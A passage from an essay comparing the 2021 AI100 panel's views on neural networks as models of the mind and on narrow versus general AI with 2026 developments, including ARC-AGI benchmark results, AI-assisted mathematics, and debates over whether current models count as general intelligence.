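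The best defense of Centaur is in the original paper, where Binz and colleagues presented a broadly predictive model of behavior as a first step toward a unified theory and included a case study of how Centaur could guide the development of new theories. Guiding theory development is a reasonable use for the model. In the three-option task, for example, the gap between 38% and 66% shows that people's choices contain a lot of regularity that the specialized model misses. Centaur doesn't identify that regularity, so researchers still have to find it and state it in a form that others can test.

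How far this approach can go depends on how much of the mind can be inferred from behavior. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that several brain functions shape behavior but are hard to infer from it. Their examples include episodic memory (memory of particular events), flexibility, emotional intelligence, and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Griffiths also helped develop Centaur, so this concern is not confined to its critics. The list overlaps with what the 2021 panel considered important about human intelligence, especially flexibility and the handling of emotion. If Mineault and colleagues are right, collecting more data on people's choices would help least with abilities the panel particularly wanted to understand.

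### Comparisons with the brain

Brain scans also provide evidence about mechanism. Binz and colleagues tried to predict brain activity from Centaur's internal activity, using scans of people reading sentences and of people doing the two-step task. They report that the model's internal activity became more closely aligned with the brain's after training on human choices, even though that training included no brain data. To check how much of the match came from the model's design alone, they also tested a network of the same design with random settings.

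The main objection is that two systems can show related activity for different reasons. If a network and a brain both respond to a sentence's topic, grammatical structure and word predictability, their activity will match statistically, even if they process these properties very differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* also stresses that today's neural networks differ fundamentally from biological ones, so researchers can't use a general resemblance between the two as evidence that they work in the same way. Present evidence supports the claim that language models represent some of the same information as the brain does when it reads, but not that they process language in the same way.

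The case is stronger in vision. In the MIT talk *What would it mean to understand intelligence?*, DiCarlo (2022), a former head of the university's brain and cognitive sciences department, called deep networks the leading hypothesis about how the brain carries out the first 200 milliseconds of visual processing. Researchers had modeled the networks partly on the anatomy of the visual system and could check them against measurements of real neurons. This supports the panel's remark about parallels between minds and deep learning in perception. DiCarlo added that the hypothesis was imperfect, that early vision is only a small part of intelligence, and that scientists still understood little of the whole.

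### What the 2026 panel added

AI100's third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared on November 10, 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the panel of 12. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) lists Peter Norvig, Sara Hooker and Toby Walsh among its members. Walsh had also served on the 2021 panel.

Smith lists the report's 12 main takeaways, and progress in understanding human intelligence is not among them. The closest is that AI is transforming science, which the panel illustrated with the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The list doesn't show how the panel answered SQ4, or whether its view of neural networks as models of the mind differed from the 2021 panel's.

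The takeaways do bear on how much AI's recent progress owes to the study of people. The first credits the main advances of the past five years to scaling, or building systems with ever more data and computing power. Iyad Rahwan, a 2026 panel member who directs research on humans and machines at a Max Planck institute in Germany, went further in a German-language interview with hpd, *„KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden“* (2026). He said researchers used to think they needed new scientific insights to build smarter machines, but found that they only had to scale up existing ideas.

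If that is right, the rapid improvement of AI since 2021 is weak evidence that anyone understands the mind better. In the 2022 talk, DiCarlo quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that what he could not create, he did not understand, and took the weaknesses of AI at the time as a sign that scientists were missing something. But developers can create a capable system without understanding how it works.

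Scaling may not remain enough. Constantin reports that high-quality data is running short and that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more in the next phase. DiCarlo pointed out that people learn from very little data. An account of how they do it could therefore become more useful to AI developers than it has been recently. This is a reason to expect more interest in the question, but it doesn't show that researchers are close to answering it.

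Rahwan also argued that behavioral scientists should study AI systems, because the computer scientists who build them don't necessarily have the right tools for understanding their effects on society. Methods that psychologists developed for people would then help explain machines. But people and machines are becoming harder to study separately. Rahwan's research group has found that AI is already influencing how people speak, so when a language model and a person respond alike in a future experiment, researchers will have to consider whether the person picked up the habit from a model.

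## Narrow and general intelligence in 2021 and since

In AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, the 2021 panel wrote that every state-of-the-art application of AI was narrow. Its main example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five in 2016. AlphaGo's successors relied much less on records of human games, and even on knowing the rules in advance, but what each one learned was still specific to its game. The panel concluded that the method was general but "the Go player was not".

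The panel described early steps toward more general systems. In self-supervised learning, a system trains on incomplete examples, such as a sentence with a word missing, so nobody has to label the data. In continual learning, a system learns tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Researchers were also getting systems to transfer knowledge from one task to another with little extra training. Common sense was still an important gap. For the panel, it included a vast and mostly unconscious knowledge of the world, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to see analogies. The panel judged AI "very far" from people in all of these and thought it might never match them without closer coupling to the physical world.

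### From a general method to a general player

The statement that all leading applications are narrow is no longer true. The panel thought language models were promising mostly because developers could fine-tune one for many narrow tasks. Developers now sell a single model for many kinds of work. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity and science among the model's strengths. Such models start from self-supervised training, so the panel's cautious view of that method is also out of date.

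The closest thing to a test of the AlphaGo point is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan. People can solve every game, and the foundation tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored up to 99.9%. In one set of runs, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. One trained system can now learn many games that are new to it, which AlphaGo could not do. But these games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, and the result doesn't mean that Astra would play Go as well as AlphaGo did.

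Astra's 99.9% depended on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. Its best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The harness used for the 99.9% also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, so its main difficulty in the standard setup seems to have been retaining what it had worked out.

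Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the higher score to the software around Astra. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, applied a useful rule in a similar dispute over an older model, GPT-5.6. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings open to every customer, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, likewise recommend testing the whole system. They admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. The comparison seems too harsh here, since the human players could also remember their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with notes alone.

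All this bears on continual learning, which I would be wrong to call solved.

 

Systems can now learn within a task and keep the results in text. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 ARC Prize contest in which agents store confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. It ran offline on an open-source model, with no weights trained on the test games, and scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. But the panel had in mind a network that itself keeps learning from one task to the next, and saving results in files is only a partial substitute for that.

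Transfer has advanced further, in a way the panel partly foresaw. The panel wrote in AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?* that robust generalization would probably require combining symbolic logic with statistical reasoning. Astra does something like this without a separate logic module. It invented a compact algebraic shorthand for the games, and when it could run code, it wrote its own planners and search programs. In 2021, people had to design special programming languages for systems that learned by generating programs.

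### Common sense and the physical world

Language models have much of the background knowledge that the panel found missing, but that knowledge has odd gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, but couldn't reliably tell the time. The report dates from April, so newer models may have closed that gap.

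The 2021 panel wrote that models had very limited ability to predict how a new intervention would change the world. ARC-AGI-3 tests a simple version of this skill, because a player must learn what each action does. Success on it would only partly demonstrate the ability the panel described, because the games always respond in the same way to the same action, which is rarely true of causes in the real world.

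The suggestion about physical coupling is harder to judge. Models have improved greatly without bodies, and some have learned a little physics from recordings. Stanford HAI describes tests of Google DeepMind's Veo 3 on more than 18,000 generated videos, in which the model simulated buoyancy and solved mazes without training on those tasks. These results count against a strong version of the panel's claim, but none of the tests involved handling real objects. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes robot tests among the many proposed measures of general intelligence, and notes that some of the proposed dimensions remain untested on Astra. The panel qualified its suggestion with "perhaps", and the qualified version is still tenable.

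### Analogy as a test case

Researchers have debated analogy in more detail than any other part of common sense. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem and found that it matched or beat college students on most of them. One kind used strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? The usual answer is *ijl*, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet.

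Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, a member of the 2021 panel, suspected that GPT models were relying on familiar material, so they repeated the letter problems with shuffled alphabets. If the alphabet begins *x, q, d, m, k* and *xqd* changes to *xqm*, then *qdm* should change to *qdk*. Anyone who has grasped the idea of "the next one along" can apply it to the new order. People continued to do well, while the GPT models did much worse than before.

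Webb and colleagues replied that the models were failing at counting instead. To find the next letter in a strange alphabet, a model has to keep track of positions in a list, and language models of that period did this badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it solved the problems about as well as people did. The reply is persuasive about the cause of the errors, but Webb and colleagues also concede that the model needed a tool for a step that people managed without one.

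ARC-AGI-2 is a harder test of the same general ability. A solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task was attempted by two to ten untrained people and solved by at least two of them. This shows that people can solve each task without training, but not that a typical person would solve them all.

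The scores below come from ARC Prize's review of 2025 and from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | not yet launched |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2, 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
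| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

The jump on ARC-AGI-3 between July and September is partly due to setup. OpenAI reported a better result for GPT-5.6 than Opus 5's after changing two settings and using its latest interface. The gains on ARC-AGI-2 don't depend on one company or on enormous computers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning contest entry, which could run offline, scored 91.25% on the private tasks, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

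These results make the conclusion of the shuffled-alphabet experiment a poor guide to current systems, although they don't repeat the experiment itself. The puzzles are new to the solver, so memorized answers would be of little help. Frieder attributes top performance to many design, inference and training choices rather than any single component, so human engineers deserve some of the credit for the contest results. Of the panel's three parts of common sense, analogy is the one for which the 2021 judgment is now least accurate.

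### Mathematics and paid work

SQ3 listed mathematical discovery as an open challenge, which the AI pioneer Raj Reddy had set in 1988. The panel noted that automated proof checkers and some brute-force theorem provers existed, but that no machine could produce an interesting new conjecture and prove it in a way people understand. The panel also described a competition to build a system that could win Olympiad gold with proofs that a computer could check. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score in 2025, but it wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

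Within a year, AI was also producing results in research mathematics. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.

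AI has therefore made the panel's judgment on proof out of date, but it is less clear whether AI meets the rest of the panel's standard. People posed the questions that these results answered, so the results are weak evidence about whether machines can come up with good conjectures. Understanding is also a problem. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

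AI agents do less well on paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives them real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement is very fast, but Astra, which had nearly cleared ARC-AGI-3, still fell short on about four projects in five. Most people couldn't match a professional in an unfamiliar trade either, so this doesn't put Astra below them. But it shows that an agent's ability to learn a small game quickly is a poor guide to whether it can finish a long and loosely specified job.

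### Whether current systems are already general

After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expressed a similar view. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It considers Astra a major advance but does not claim it is AGI.

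In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that general intelligence is already here. They reason that because no person is good at everything, general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every field. In their view it requires breadth and enough depth, but not a humanlike body or brain. People credit one another with intelligence because of what they do, and the four conclude that current models qualify by the same standard, since they converse, solve hard problems and write programs across a very wide range of subjects.

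The weak point is the step from human evidence to machine evidence. Because of *g*, someone who wins an Olympiad medal can almost certainly read a clock, but the same inference is unsafe for a model. Chen and colleagues could answer that they don't need this inference, because researchers have observed models' breadth directly, and that people have strange gaps too. The remaining dispute is over how many gaps, and what kinds, a general intelligence may have.

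Other researchers try to measure those gaps. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), took a well-educated adult as the standard and scored models on ten broad abilities drawn from research on human intelligence. GPT-5 scored 57%, with almost nothing for storing long-term memories, though that result is now more than a year old. Burnell and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, proposed a different list of ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They argue that a serious weakness in any one would probably leave a system unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. They propose giving the same unpublished tasks to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then plotting where the system falls among the people on each faculty.

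This is more informative than a yes or no, but the list of faculties comes from the study of people. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines may have others that people lack. They can reasonably reply that human abilities are the right list if the aim is to match humans, and that they measure what a system accomplishes, not how. In practice, good tests are scarce for several faculties, including learning and social cognition. The profiles they published in March 2026 are of hypothetical systems. Even with a complete profile, people could disagree about how well a system must do, since beating the median adult on all ten faculties is much easier than reaching the 99th percentile.

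Mitchell doubts that test scores mean the same thing for machines as for people. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), she says that cognitive scientists' idea of intelligence is much broader than solving tasks and includes learning from other people and acting in the physical world. She adds that success on benchmarks often doesn't carry over to practice. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works through nonhuman mechanisms. If so, a correct answer from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a person. Mitchell proposes borrowing methods from research on babies and animals, because psychologists can't assume they know how those minds work either. One cautionary example is a horse that seemed to do arithmetic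 in the early 1900s but was reading cues from the people around it.

The recent mathematics is awkward for this view, because nobody could have given a model cues to a counterexample that nobody knew. John Krakauer, a neuroscientist who organized the Santa Fe meeting with Mitchell, said in April that art and science were particularly hard to reduce to solving tasks, but AI has since done a good deal of science by solving tasks. Mitchell's position still holds if it is a claim about mechanism and measurement. A proof can be correct however the model found it, so testing whether the model understands as people do requires separate experiments. Chen and colleagues could accept this, because they never made humanlike understanding a condition of general intelligence.

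None of the 12 takeaways that Smith lists from the 2026 AI100 panel's report mentions AGI. The panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, said in a statement quoted by Constantin that "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021. The 2021 panel's description of the field as entirely narrow therefore no longer applies, but a tool can have many uses without being as flexible as a human. The 2026 panel also observed that few people had predicted where AI would be by 2026, and warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. A week after the report was published, GPT-6.2 scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.
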